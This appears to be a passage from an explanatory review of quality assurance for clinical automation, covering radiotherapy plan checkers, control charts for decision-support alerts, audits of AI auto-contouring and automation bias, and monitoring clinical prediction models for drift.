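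A rule-based plan checker tests a plan's settings against written rules. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* describes one that warns staff if the beams do not all have the same isocentre. Staff can ignore this warning if the plan is meant to have several isocentres.

*Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy using automated plan check* (Liu, Bush and colleagues, 2019) describes an automated checker for radiotherapy plans that Stanford University introduced in January 2018. It started with 24 checks and had 89 within nine months. The planner ran it and corrected any errors before the physician reviewed the plan, and the physicist ran it again after the physician approved the plan. The team judged that 42 of the 101 items in a physics review were suitable for full or partial automation. They left target contours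 for physicians to review.

Errors that staff reported after the physician's approval fell from 16.1 to 4.1 per 100 plans, or by about 75%. Mismatches between the plan and the prescription fell by 83%, and wrong instructions for moving the patient to the isocentre fell by 84%. The paper also gives an average fall of 52.9% across all reported errors, which may be lower than 75% because it is an average over different kinds of error.

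These results come from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. Staff may have reported errors less consistently in some periods, and the department introduced other policies at the same time. It also hired four new planners, but that would more likely have increased errors than reduced them. A more basic problem is that physicists used the checker as well as planners. If physicists relied on it and looked less closely at everything else, they would have found and reported fewer of the errors it missed, and the count would have fallen even if those errors had become more common.

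Liu and colleagues addressed part of this problem using the checker's records. The share of failed checks fell from 13.3% when planners first ran it to 4.5% on the final run, so planners did correct errors because of it. But some had started to leave errors for the checker to find, which would inflate the first figure.

In a small comparison, physicists found five errors in the ten plans prepared without the checker and one error in the ten prepared with it. If each error was in a different plan, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Physicists also spent about 10 minutes less on each plan prepared with the checker, partly because they had fewer errors to correct.

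Liu and colleagues cite two other results in the same direction. At one clinic, plan revisions fell from 18% to 11.2%, and another had 60% fewer patient delays in the six months after it introduced a checker. Together, these results make it likely that plan checkers reduce the errors they have rules for, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are faulty and a check has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 9 of the 10 faulty plans and about 50 (5%) of the 990 sound ones. So only 9 of the 59 flags, or 15%, are for real faults.

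If staff added a second, independent check with the same accuracy and investigated every plan that either check flagged, they would find 9.9 of the 10 faulty plans on average instead of 9, but false alarms would almost double to 97. Based on the figures from Wegener and colleagues, the target-dose comparison would flag about 9 of the 10 faulty plans and 297 sound ones. Gamma analysis would flag only 33 sound plans but miss about half of the faulty ones.

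The more checks a program runs, the more likely it is to flag a sound plan by mistake. For 95% of sound plans to pass all 89 checks in a program like Stanford's, each check could wrongly flag only about one sound plan in 1,700, assuming false alarms are independent. Simple comparisons, such as whether two doses match, can probably meet that limit, but checks that judge the shape of a contour probably can't.

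Elizabeth Covington, a physicist at the University of Michigan, warned at a 2023 conference that clinics should not release automatic checks too soon, because false alarms teach users to ignore flags. She also wants everyone to have documentation of what each check does (McEntee, 2023, *Automation in the radiotherapy workflow*). Her group rates a program's risk by how many patients it affects, how directly it can influence treatment and how hard its errors are for an outsider to find.

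### Relying on the checker

A plan checker is itself an automated system, so people can become complacent about it. If someone disables a rule by mistake, the checker shows no warning, just as it would for a sound plan. The same problem occurred with the lead-test reminders in Boston. Stanford's checker reduces this risk by showing "PASS" or "WARN" for every check, so a disabled check would be missing from the list, though few users are likely to notice its absence among 89 lines.

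A correct flag is also useless if nobody acts on it. Vandewinckele and colleagues estimated that a planner would overlook the automatic report only 3% of the time. That estimate may be optimistic, because reviewers in the hazard tests often missed things in front of them.

The main argument for plan checkers is that a narrow, well-tested check is still more reliable than a person's memory. A program can compare the planned and prescribed doses in every plan, even at the end of a long day, and developers can test it with planted errors before release, as Liu and colleagues did. In actual reviews, physicists missed most of the errors they could have detected. A program should also find many mismatches between a plan's margin and a clinic's standard more easily than a physicist with an on-screen ruler, if the standard is in a form the program can read.

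Whether this outweighs the effect of complacency depends on how many errors the rules cover. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 67% of errors, as in the mock charts. Suppose also that a checker catches 90% of the errors its rules cover, and that reviewers who rely on it catch only 20% of the errors it misses. Together they catch 92% of the errors the rules cover but only 20% of the others, so the checker increases the total caught only if its rules cover more than about 65% of errors. If reviewers caught half of the errors the checker missed, the rules would need to cover only about 38%.

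## Tracking alerts, contours and human corrections over time

Automatic checks test one patient's result at a time, so they can miss a fault if each affected result looks normal. In Boston, no single screen revealed the lost thyroid reminders, but a plot of the daily counts showed the decline. Hospitals can plot such counts routinely, and can also track contours and the corrections staff make to them. The usual tool is the control chart, which factories have long used to detect when a process has changed.

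### How a control chart works

A control chart plots a measurement, such as the number of times an alert appears each week, in time order. Staff choose a baseline period in which the process seemed to work normally, and the mean for that period becomes the centre line. The control limits usually lie three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above and below it. If the values follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 0.27% of them fall outside these limits by chance. Limits at two standard deviations reveal smaller changes, but about 4.6% of values fall outside them by chance.

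For counts of independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the mean. If an alert appears 100 times a week on average, its weekly count has a standard deviation of about 10, and limits set three standard deviations from the mean are 70 and 130.

A small but lasting change may never push a point outside the limits. Charts therefore use extra rules, many of them from a set of eight that Lloyd Nelson published in 1984. Three are common in medical monitoring:

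- an outlier is one point outside the limits
- a shift is nine successive points on the same side of the centre line
- a drift is six successive points that all rise or all fall

If nothing has changed, each point is about as likely to be above the centre line as below it. The chance that nine successive points are all above it is (1/2)⁹, and the chance that they are all below it is the same, so the chance of either is

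2 × (1/2)⁹ = 1/256, or about 0.4%

The drift rule has a similar false-alarm rate. Six different values can be ordered in 720 ways, of which one steadily rises and one steadily falls, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/720, or about 0.3%.

These chances are small for one chart, but a hospital may have hundreds. If it plots weekly counts for 200 alerts that are all working normally, there is about a 54% chance at any given time that at least one chart has its last nine points all on one side. A single chart produces such a run by chance about once every 511 points, so 200 weekly charts would give about 20 false shift alarms a year, and the outlier rule would add about 28. With daily counts, the total would be about 340 a year.

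Real counts probably produce even more false alarms, because consecutive values tend to be similar. A flu outbreak, for example, can keep a count high for weeks even though the alert is working properly.

### Counting alerts in Oregon

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of monthly and weekly counts for 226 alerts at a university hospital in Portland, Oregon. Together, the alerts were active for 8,300 alert-months (one alert active for one month). An expert looked at every plot of these counts and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. The team then searched the change records and interviewed the staff who maintained the alerts. Four of the 21 were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unresolved.

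Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before. An alert about ordering the blood thinner enoxaparin had appeared 60 to 100 times a month, but this fell to fewer than 10 after pharmacy staff changed a drug list. (The paper dates the fall to May 2015 but the list change to July, so one date is probably wrong.) An alert about missing height measurements stopped when the department it targeted was closed in the record system. A flu vaccination alert did not appear for two winters because nobody had switched it back on. The fourth alert, about drugs for coronary artery disease, appeared at least twice as often on the day somebody edited it, although the edit should have made it appear less often.

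Such discoveries are unusual. Wright and colleagues' 2018 study collected 68 alert malfunctions from 14 American sites, most of them discovered through user reports.

Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months would mean about one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unresolved cases were also malfunctions, the rate would be nearly four a year, still excluding any fault that did not look odd on a plot. The nine cases were hard to resolve partly because the record system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever somebody edited it. Kassakian and colleagues think they could have explained more of them if they had seen the changes soon after they happened.

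The researchers also tested whether control charts could replace the expert. Only 154 of the 226 alerts had a stable enough history to chart. Among these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 that the expert had picked out, along with 44 others, for a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of 29%.

Both figures use the expert's visual judgment as the reference standard, so they measure agreement with the expert rather than success at finding malfunctions. Nobody investigated the other 44 alerts, so some may have malfunctions the expert missed. The paper describes a chart signal for three of the four confirmed malfunctions, but not for the flu alert, which has no steady baseline because it is supposed to be seasonal.

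Very rare and very common alerts are also hard to chart. An alert that appears nine times a month on average has a lower limit, three standard deviations below the mean, of 9 − 3 × 3 = 0, so even a month without alerts is not an outlier. An alert that appears 10,000 times a month has limits only 3% from its mean, so a month with slightly fewer alerts can set off an alarm. Kassakian and colleagues assumed that the number of eligible patients varied by less than 20%, but for a common alert a much smaller variation can cause a false alarm.

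### Detecting gradual changes

*Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six statistical models on four alerts at Brigham and Women's that had known malfunctions. Five of the models detected the faults in the lead-test alert and a pneumonia vaccination alert. The sixth, which compares medians, detected the fault in the amiodarone alert.

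The difference may be due to how the faults developed. The lead-test alert stopped because its rule's conditions could no longer be met, while the amiodarone reminders declined slowly over several years. But four alerts are too few to rank the models, and a test on alerts with known faults gives little evidence of how many false alarms a model would cause across a whole hospital. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes another comparison, by Pellet and colleagues, in which a regression method that kept updating itself outperformed control charts at finding safety problems in health software.

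Updating the baseline can also hide a slow fault. Suppose an alert starts at 400 a month and its count falls by 1% every month. With a fixed baseline, the lower limit is 340, and the expected count falls below it after 17 months, though the shift rule would probably detect the decline earlier. If the program instead recalculates the centre line from the previous six months, the expected count stays only about 14 below the centre line, well within the limits, and the alert can fade away without ever producing an outlier.

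Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that included Brigham and Women's, combined several kinds of monitoring after it introduced a new record system in 2015. Staff ran each new alert silently for at least two weeks, recording when it would have appeared without displaying it. They compared the count with the number of patients they expected and read a sample of the charts. At this stage, 92 of 248 new or revised alerts (37%) had a malfunction or considerable room for improvement. Staff found problems with 45 (18%) just after release, nearly all caused by the move from the test system to the live one.

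A program ran every week on the alerts already in use, of which there were about 570 by June 2017. It forecast each alert's count from past counts and estimated how heavily the forecast had to rely on the most recent ones. A steady alert is predictable from its long-term history, so heavy reliance on recent counts suggests that something has changed. In one case, the program detected that advice on ordering scans was not appearing because of a problem with an outside company's service.

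Partners tested the program on 380 graphs that two members of staff had classified by eye. It had a sensitivity of 75.0%, a specificity of 96.2% and a positive predictive value of 30.0%. These percentages imply that only eight of the graphs were abnormal, and that the program flagged six of them and 14 normal ones. With so few abnormal graphs, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. If the same rates held for 570 alerts, the program would flag about 30 of them, 21 by mistake. That seems manageable, at least if staff don't have to investigate the same false alarms every week.

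### Faults that an alert count cannot show

An alert can be wrong even when its count stays steady. If the rule has contained a mistake since its first day, the baseline count already reflects that mistake, so the chart shows no change. The silent trial at Partners could catch such mistakes because staff compared the count with an outside expectation and looked at actual patients.

Changes can also cancel each other out in an alert's total count. At Partners, an alert reminded doctors to prevent blood clots in newly admitted patients. One correction made it appear slightly more often and another slightly less often, so the total hardly moved, although it now appeared for more of the right patients and fewer of the wrong ones. Two faults could cancel out in the same way, and an alert could appear for 50 wrong patients instead of 50 right ones without changing the count.

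A fault that affects a small group is also easy to miss. If an alert appears 100 times a week and stops working for a clinic that accounts for two of those, the weekly count falls by only a fifth of its standard deviation. Separate charts for each clinic would make the loss easier to see but would also produce more false alarms.

Alert counts also don't show whether an alert gives the right advice or appears in time. In the case report *Importance of clinical decision support system response time monitoring*, Rubins, Wright and colleagues (2019) argue for measuring alert response times as well as how often alerts appear.

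Staff can find some of these faults by reading patients' records. If they check 60 randomly chosen alerts and all are correct, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the alerts are wrong, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95.4%. But to find missing alerts, they have to sample patients who had no alert.

Overrides, in which clinicians dismiss an alert, may also point to malfunctions, since Al Wahsh and colleagues name them as one result. But clinicians override most alerts even when the alerts work properly, and they can't override one that never appears.

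### Measuring corrections to contours

Contouring software produces an outline for almost every patient, so clinics learn little from counting its outputs. They can instead save both the software's outline and the one the physician approves, and measure the difference. This adds no work for the reviewers, who correct the outlines anyway.

One common measure is the surface Dice similarity, the share of the two outlines' surfaces that lies within a chosen distance of the other surface. With a tolerance of 3 mm, it is

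(A₃ + B₃) ÷ (A + B)

A and B are the areas of the two surfaces, and A₃ and B₃ are the areas of the parts of each that lie within 3 mm of the other. If A and B are 100 and 110 square centimetres, and A₃ and B₃ are 90 and 99, the score is (90 + 99) ÷ (100 + 110) = 0.90. The score is 1 when every part of each surface lies within 3 mm of the other, and 0 when no part does.

The tolerance keeps trivial differences from affecting the score, but it also hides small systematic ones. If a reviewer enlarges an outline by 2 mm in every direction, the score is still 1. Clinics therefore often add other measures. The ordinary Dice similarity compares volumes (twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two volumes), and the added path length measures how much of the outline a reviewer had to redraw. The simplest measure is the share of contours that nobody changed.

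### Six months in Eindhoven

Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, built such a system at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. It automatically saved each set of contours immediately after the software drew them and again after the physician approved the plan. In the first six months, it compared 3,093 pairs of contours on four measures, including surface Dice at 3 mm.

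The researchers adapted three of Nelson's rules. They set the limits at two standard deviations, or at equivalent percentiles when the values were not normally distributed. To reduce false alarms, they counted a contour as an outlier only if at least three of the four measures were outside their limits. One measure was enough to trigger the shift or drift rule, and the shift rule ignored values within 0.5% of the centre.

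The system flagged 93 contours (3.0%) as outliers. Staff had corrected 88 of them unusually heavily and 5 unusually little. The researchers investigated all 93 and found that 12 were human errors. Others came from unusual anatomy, such as fluid in the lungs or air-filled bowel near the lungs, and the team saved five such patients' cases as possible examples for retraining the software.

The most important finding was that after a software upgrade, about 15 weeks into monitoring, outliers became more common for the humerus (the upper arm bone) and rarer for the heart. The humerus data had never triggered the shift rule with the old version but triggered it four times with the new one, and the moving average left the control limits. A clinic that tracked only the average across all organs might have missed both changes.

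Users noticed the problem with the humerus in their daily work at the same time, which supports the finding but also means that the chart did not reveal a fault people had overlooked. The other 12 shifts were temporary, and the only drift, for the brainstem, did not change the average. Chance could explain several of these. If each of the 3,093 comparisons were equally likely to fall above or below the centre, one measure would produce about six runs of nine by chance, and the system used four related measures. This estimate is rough because the tolerance and the many identical scores for unedited contours would reduce the number.

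Van Acht and colleagues did not test the system's sensitivity or specificity. They consider the 3.0% outlier rate acceptable for continuous monitoring, although normally distributed data would give about 4.6%. An outlier rate doesn't measure how many faulty contours the system would catch. They calculated the limits from the same six months of data as the outlier rate, so some contours would fall outside them however good or bad the software was. To measure sensitivity, they would have to add known faults to the data. A research grant from the maker of the contouring software supported the first author.

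The baselines for some organs were also based on few contours. The researchers set limits for any organ with more than ten, while other work they cite recommends a sample of 300 for charts of individual values.

### Why fewer corrections are hard to interpret

A correction depends on both the software and the reviewer. If the software draws a bad contour and the reviewer approves it unchanged, the original and approved outlines are identical and the contour gets a perfect score. The software therefore appears to improve when reviewers become complacent and correct fewer errors.

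When reviewers edit fewer contours, the software may be making fewer errors or the reviewers may be correcting a smaller share of them, and correction records alone don't show which. In a hypothetical clinic, the software makes an error that needs correcting in half of its contours, and reviewers correct 80% of those errors. They edit 40% of all contours and leave errors in 10%. A year later, they edit only 20%. If the software has halved its errors and reviewers still correct 80% of them, 5% of contours still contain an error. If the software is no better and reviewers now correct only 40% of its errors, 30% of contours still contain one.

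Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, encountered this problem at a London hospital. They compared the software's contours with the approved ones for 1,255 patients over 18 months, in nine two-month periods. About 40 people did the contouring. The share of unedited contours rose from 21.5% to 40%, and the mean surface Dice rose from 0.87 to 0.97.

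At least four explanations fit these figures. The software had improved in places. For example, its outlines of the heart with part of the pulmonary artery had stopped too low until the manufacturer updated the model after about six months. Standards had also converged. The department changed its definition of the femoral head, the top of the thigh bone, to match the software's, and set the software to enlarge its spinal cord outlines by 1 mm to match local practice.

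When Mason and colleagues excluded these three structures, the mean surface Dice was similar throughout, but the share of unedited contours still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%. Staff had apparently stopped making many small edits, which hardly affect surface Dice at a 3 mm tolerance. Staff said they no longer corrected parts of an outline that did not influence the plan, such as stretches of the spinal canal far from the target. This may be sensible. The Eindhoven hospital had told its staff not to spend too much time on structures known to have no clinical impact.

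Automation bias, the fourth explanation, would also make small edits disappear. Mason and colleagues say they do not know whether staff changed their practice deliberately or through automation bias, and that both probably contributed. They mention bias as a possible reason why staff edited the main airways less, but that decrease was based on only 27 contours and could be chance.

The mix of patients can change too. Edits to outlines of the brachial plexus, a network of nerves near the shoulder, became rarer when the department began outlining it for breast and lung patients, whose treatment required less precision.

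The audit did find individual problems. In one two-month period, the software outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients, and the hospital reported this to the manufacturer. For one brain patient, staff had used the wrong contouring tool. In a few other cases, the software's outline was fine, but somebody had edited it incorrectly. Either reviewers had corrected the software's errors or the errors had no clinical effect. But the audit looked for unusually large edits, so it was much better at finding errors that reviewers had corrected than errors they had missed.

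In principle, a chart with upper and lower limits can flag unusually little editing, but the score often has no room to rise. In Eindhoven, the median surface Dice was 1.00, the maximum, for 18 of the 32 structures reported. If reviewers stopped checking those structures, the charts would show only that the occasional low scores had disappeared.

### Ways to tell the explanations apart

Clinics need information from outside the correction records to find out why editing has declined. The table shows what four additional tests would probably find under each explanation.

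| Explanation | Software on fixed test cases | Approved contours against an expert's blinded redrawing | Editing by different users | Effect of skipped edits on dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better contours | Improves | Agreement stays good | Falls for everyone | Small |
| Agreed standards | Unchanged, if people adapted to the software | Good agreement if the expert uses the same standard | Becomes more alike | Small |
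| Sensible economy | Unchanged | Differences mainly far from the target | Falls for those who have adopted it | Small |
| Automation bias | Unchanged | Differences near the target as well | Falls more for some than for others | Sometimes large |

Fixed test cases are scans with trusted contours. Staff run them through the software at regular intervals and after every upgrade. Since the scans stay the same, any change in the result comes from the software or its settings. But the test does not involve the reviewers. Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues warn in *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring* that repeated test cases and periodic audits may both fail to detect automation bias or tired reviewers. They piloted a monitoring product to detect these problems, and their poster appears on the website of a company that sells radiotherapy equipment.

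In blinded re-contouring, an expert redraws a sample of organs without seeing the software's outline or the approved one. If the approved outlines are consistently closer to the software's than to the expert's, reviewers may have deferred to the software. Experts also disagree with each other, so a second expert should redraw the same sample to show how much disagreement is normal. This takes so much time that few clinics could do it for more than a small sample.

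Comparing users takes less work because the clinic already has the data. If one person edits far less than colleagues with similar patients and the same software, the software can't explain the difference. In *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, Nealon, Han and Kry (2024) report that their system detected unusual editing due to software errors, unexpected uses of the software and automation bias. According to Mason and colleagues, the study found that one planner edited differently from the others. The clinic can't tell from a difference alone who is right, since the person who edits least may have stopped making unnecessary changes.

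Charts for individual users would also be slow. If the 1,255 London patients had been divided evenly among 40 people, each person would have contoured fewer than two a month. Even for an organ that appears in every patient, collecting nine successive points would take about five months.

Calculating the dose is the most direct way to tell whether skipping corrections was reasonable or harmful. Staff can take the corrections an expert would have made and calculate whether they change the dose to the target or nearby organs. If they don't, skipping them was reasonable. Mason and colleagues would like to add this calculation and an analysis by user, but their current systems make that difficult.

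### A software update in Beijing

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined some of these tests in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, a study of three groups of 50 patients with rectal cancer at a cancer hospital in Beijing. Oncologists drew the first group's contours by hand, before the hospital introduced contouring software in 2018. For the second group, they edited contours from the software's first version, and for the third, they edited contours from an updated version introduced in December 2024.

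The researchers also ran the first version retrospectively on the scans of the patients whose contours were drawn by hand, to measure how far the software differed from oncologists who had never seen its outlines. The table shows the average ordinary Dice similarity between the software's contours and the final ones, so its figures can't be compared with the surface Dice scores from London.

| Patients | Software version | Target | Organs |
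|---|---|---|---|
| Contoured by hand | First, run retrospectively | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Contoured with the first version | First | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Contoured with the updated version | Updated | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The software was the same in the first two rows, so better software can't explain why agreement on the organs rose from 0.80 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues conclude that the software probably guided the oncologists, who may have accepted its mistakes, adopted its more consistent standard, or left harmless differences alone. The difference for the target was not statistically significant (p = 0.067), perhaps because oncologists took more care over it. The groups were similar in age, sex, cancer stage and tumour position but came from different years, so other changes in practice may also have contributed.

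A blinded test makes the rise after the update easier to interpret. Two senior oncologists rated unedited contours from both versions for 21 other patients without knowing which version had drawn them. The updated version averaged 4.02 out of 5 and the first version 3.26. The updated version scored higher for 15 patients and the same for the other six. Its reputation could not have influenced the ratings, so at least part of the decline in editing probably reflects better contours.

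The reported fall in "failures", from 3.30% to 0.64%, is weaker evidence. The researchers counted a failure when the Dice similarity between the software's contour and the final one fell outside control limits set at three standard deviations. A bad contour that the oncologists accepted would not count, so the failure rate would also fall if they deferred more to the software.

Six oncologists also contoured the 21 patients, some by hand and some with each version of the software, and no oncologist contoured the same patient twice. Pairs of oncologists who used the updated version agreed more closely on the target (0.95) than pairs who worked by hand (0.92). The software may have made them more consistent, but two people who start from the same draft will agree more even if the draft is wrong. Contours made with the updated version were also closer to the ones the hospital had used for treatment.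 If any of those treatment contours had begun as software drafts, the comparison would favour the software.

Wang and colleagues give good evidence that oncologists preferred the contours produced after the update. They did not calculate doses, which they name as a major limitation, so their study does not show whether the differences that oncologists stopped correcting would have changed any patient's treatment.

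## Detecting a decaying prediction model when outcomes are late or altered by treatment

Corrections to contours are hard to interpret because they depend on the reviewers. Prediction models can also be hard to monitor, even though their predictions can be compared with patients' outcomes. Outcomes often arrive late, hospitals may record them for only some patients, and clinicians who act on a prediction can prevent the event it warned of.

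If a model predicts death within a year, the hospital has to wait a year to judge its first predictions. Even quick feedback is often selective. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), clinicians at one site rated only 14.9% of the AI reports they received over 13 weeks. They approved 498 of the 638 reports they rated (78%). The approval rate for all the reports could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on what clinicians thought of the 3,600 or so they didn't rate. The extremes are unlikely, but clinicians may have rated mainly the reports that impressed or annoyed them.

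The definition of the outcome can also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) describes how international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, replacing criteria based on signs of inflammation with ones based on organ dysfunction. Models built on the old definition performed erratically against the new one, although they might still have predicted sepsis under the old definition.

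### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who will have the event than to those who won't. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. A model that predicts twice the true risk for every patient still ranks them correctly, so the error doesn't change its AUROC, but its predictions can lead to the wrong treatment. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026) gives the example of an infection in patients on peritoneal dialysis, which uses a catheter in the abdomen. If a model predicts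 a 60% risk that treatment will fail when the true risk is 30%, doctors might remove the catheter unnecessarily, and the patient could permanently lose this form of dialysis.

Whether discrimination or calibration suffers depends on the kind of dataset shift.

| What changes | Example | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of patients (covariate shift) | More elderly patients arrive | Can rise or fall, because some groups are harder to rank | Holds if the model is right for every kind of patient |
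| How often the outcome occurs (prevalence shift) | A disease becomes more common but looks the same | Stays the same | Suffers |
| The relation between measurements and outcome (concept shift) | A virus makes fever a poorer sign of bacterial sepsis | Suffers if the order of patients' risks changes | Usually suffers |

In a pure prevalence shift, every patient's odds of the outcome change by the same factor. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes a pneumonia model developed on data in which 3.2% of the children died and tested on data in which 9.6% died. The odds of death were about 3.2 times as high in the test data. If nothing else had changed, a child with a predicted risk of 10% would have had a true risk of about 26%, but the ranking of the children by risk would have been the same. Adjusting the model for the higher death rate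 did not fully correct it, probably because the links between the children's symptoms and death also differed.

### Good ranking and worsening predictions in Western Australia

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. They built it with data from 2016 and 2017 and applied it, unchanged, to 455,496 visits to the same hospital from 2018 to 2023. The mean AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the original data, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 0.012 to 0.047.

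A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have seen no problem. But bed managers need the total number of admissions, and the model's daily forecast was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds, or about 12% of the roughly 63 admissions a day. The error was 0.04 beds in the data used to build the model, but a model nearly always gets the total right for that data, so the comparison exaggerates the decline. The worst quarter was early 2022, during the region's first major wave of COVID-19.

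In other cases discrimination falls quickly. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* (2025) reports that the AUROC of models predicting antibiotic resistance fell within 6 to 12 months, possibly because the bacteria had changed. Hospitals therefore need to track both measures.

### Monitoring with outcomes

The simplest way to monitor calibration is to compare the number of events with the sum of the predicted risks every month. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can detect smaller changes because it adds up the differences over time. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a version for clinical models:

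1. Collect outcomes from an initial period and estimate how they relate to the model's predictions.
2. For each new patient, subtract the expected risk from the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. Weight the difference by the prediction as well, to detect changes that affect mainly high-risk or low-risk patients.
3. Add up the differences from every possible starting date to the present, and keep the largest total in either direction. This allows for not knowing when a change began.
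4. Simulate many series of outcomes in which nothing has changed, and set the limit so that only a chosen share of them would ever cross it.
5. Raise an alarm when the real total crosses the limit.

Suppose the expected risk is 10% but the true risk rises to 15%. Each patient then adds 0.05 to the total on average. After 100 patients the total is about 5, which is hard to distinguish from chance because the standard deviation is 3. After 400 patients the total is about 20, while the standard deviation is only 6.

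Feng and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia, using past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They started monitoring in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. On the chart, the change appeared to have begun in May, so detection took several months even though this outcome is known soon after surgery. Possible causes include a new policy on anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of patients during the pandemic. The researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the alarm alone is not strong evidence of decay.

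### Monitoring without outcomes

When outcomes arrive late or are expensive to collect, a hospital can check whether new patients' data differ from earlier data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals.

The Toronto team ran the model on earlier patients and on new ones, then compared the two sets of outputs, which is easier than comparing 91 measurements per patient. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the two sets. To check whether that distance is larger than chance would produce, analysts can pool the patients, shuffle them into two groups many times and measure the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the patients have probably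 changed. The team repeated its test daily on the latest 14 days of data. At a 5% significance level, daily testing would produce false alarms on about 18 days a year.

The results show that a hospital can't judge a change by how important it sounds. Two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one, and the system detected no shift. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests produced shifts. With one of them, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

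Inputs can also shift without an obvious loss of performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto. Their test combined a summary of each image with the model's outputs. It detected the arrival of COVID-19, but the model's average AUROC for 14 findings barely changed. An average can hide worse performance on one finding, so this doesn't prove that the shift was harmless.

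Kore and colleagues also found that these tests need a lot of data. With 4,000 images, the test detected an artificial increase in the share of men only when the increase reached 40%, and with 500 images it didn't detect the increase at all. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) created shifts that were harmless by design. A chest X-ray classifier converts each image into a long list of numbers, and some combinations of those numbers have no effect on its final layer's output. The researchers altered only those combinations. The outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places, and an alarm that monitored them stayed silent, but an alarm that monitored the internal numbers went off in all six tests.

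They also made the opposite kind of change, using two newer classifiers and altering the outputs enough to worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The alarm on the internal numbers missed all four of these harmful changes, but the alarm on the outputs caught them. Because the changes were artificial, they give little indication of how often either kind occurs in hospitals. The results do show that an alarm about inputs is a reason to look for a new scanner or a data fault, rather than evidence that predictions have become worse.

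Another approach is to estimate performance without new labels. Badea and colleagues used half of a set of 4,000 labelled images to train a second model that estimated the classifier's error on each image from the classifier's outputs. They used the other half to choose a cut-off above which the error was probably large. The program could then count how many new, unlabelled images exceeded it. But the second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, so the researchers do not consider this a fair test of the approach.

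A simpler signal, the change in the average predicted probability, gave better estimates of how much the Brier score had worsened. Its average error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the average of other image changes. But it was worse than the guess at estimating losses in AUROC.

None of these methods can detect a change in risk among patients whose measurements look the same as before. If a new strain of bacteria doubles such patients' risk of death, the model's inputs and outputs don't change, so only outcomes can reveal the problem. A hospital could use alarms from these methods to decide when to collect extra outcomes, but it should also check outcomes in a regular random sample of patients when there is no alarm.

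### When treatment makes a sound model look wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early, which halves the risk, and 20 develop sepsis. The model predicted 40 cases, so it seems to overestimate the risk twofold, even though 40% was the correct risk without early treatment.

Other combinations of risk and treatment would give the same count.

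| True risk without treatment | Effect of treatment | Cases among 100 patients | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Halves the risk | 20 | Keep the model and the treatment |
| 30% | Cuts the risk by a third | 20 | Keep the treatment and correct the model |
| 20% | None | 20 | Correct the model and reconsider the treatment |

Discrimination can also fall. Suppose the hospital also has 900 unflagged patients with a 5% risk. The flag's AUROC would be 0.70 without treatment but is 0.61 with it, because treatment prevents sepsis in some flagged patients who would have developed it.

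*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a "victim of its own success" and also describes the reverse, a self-fulfilling prophecy. In its invented example, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction.

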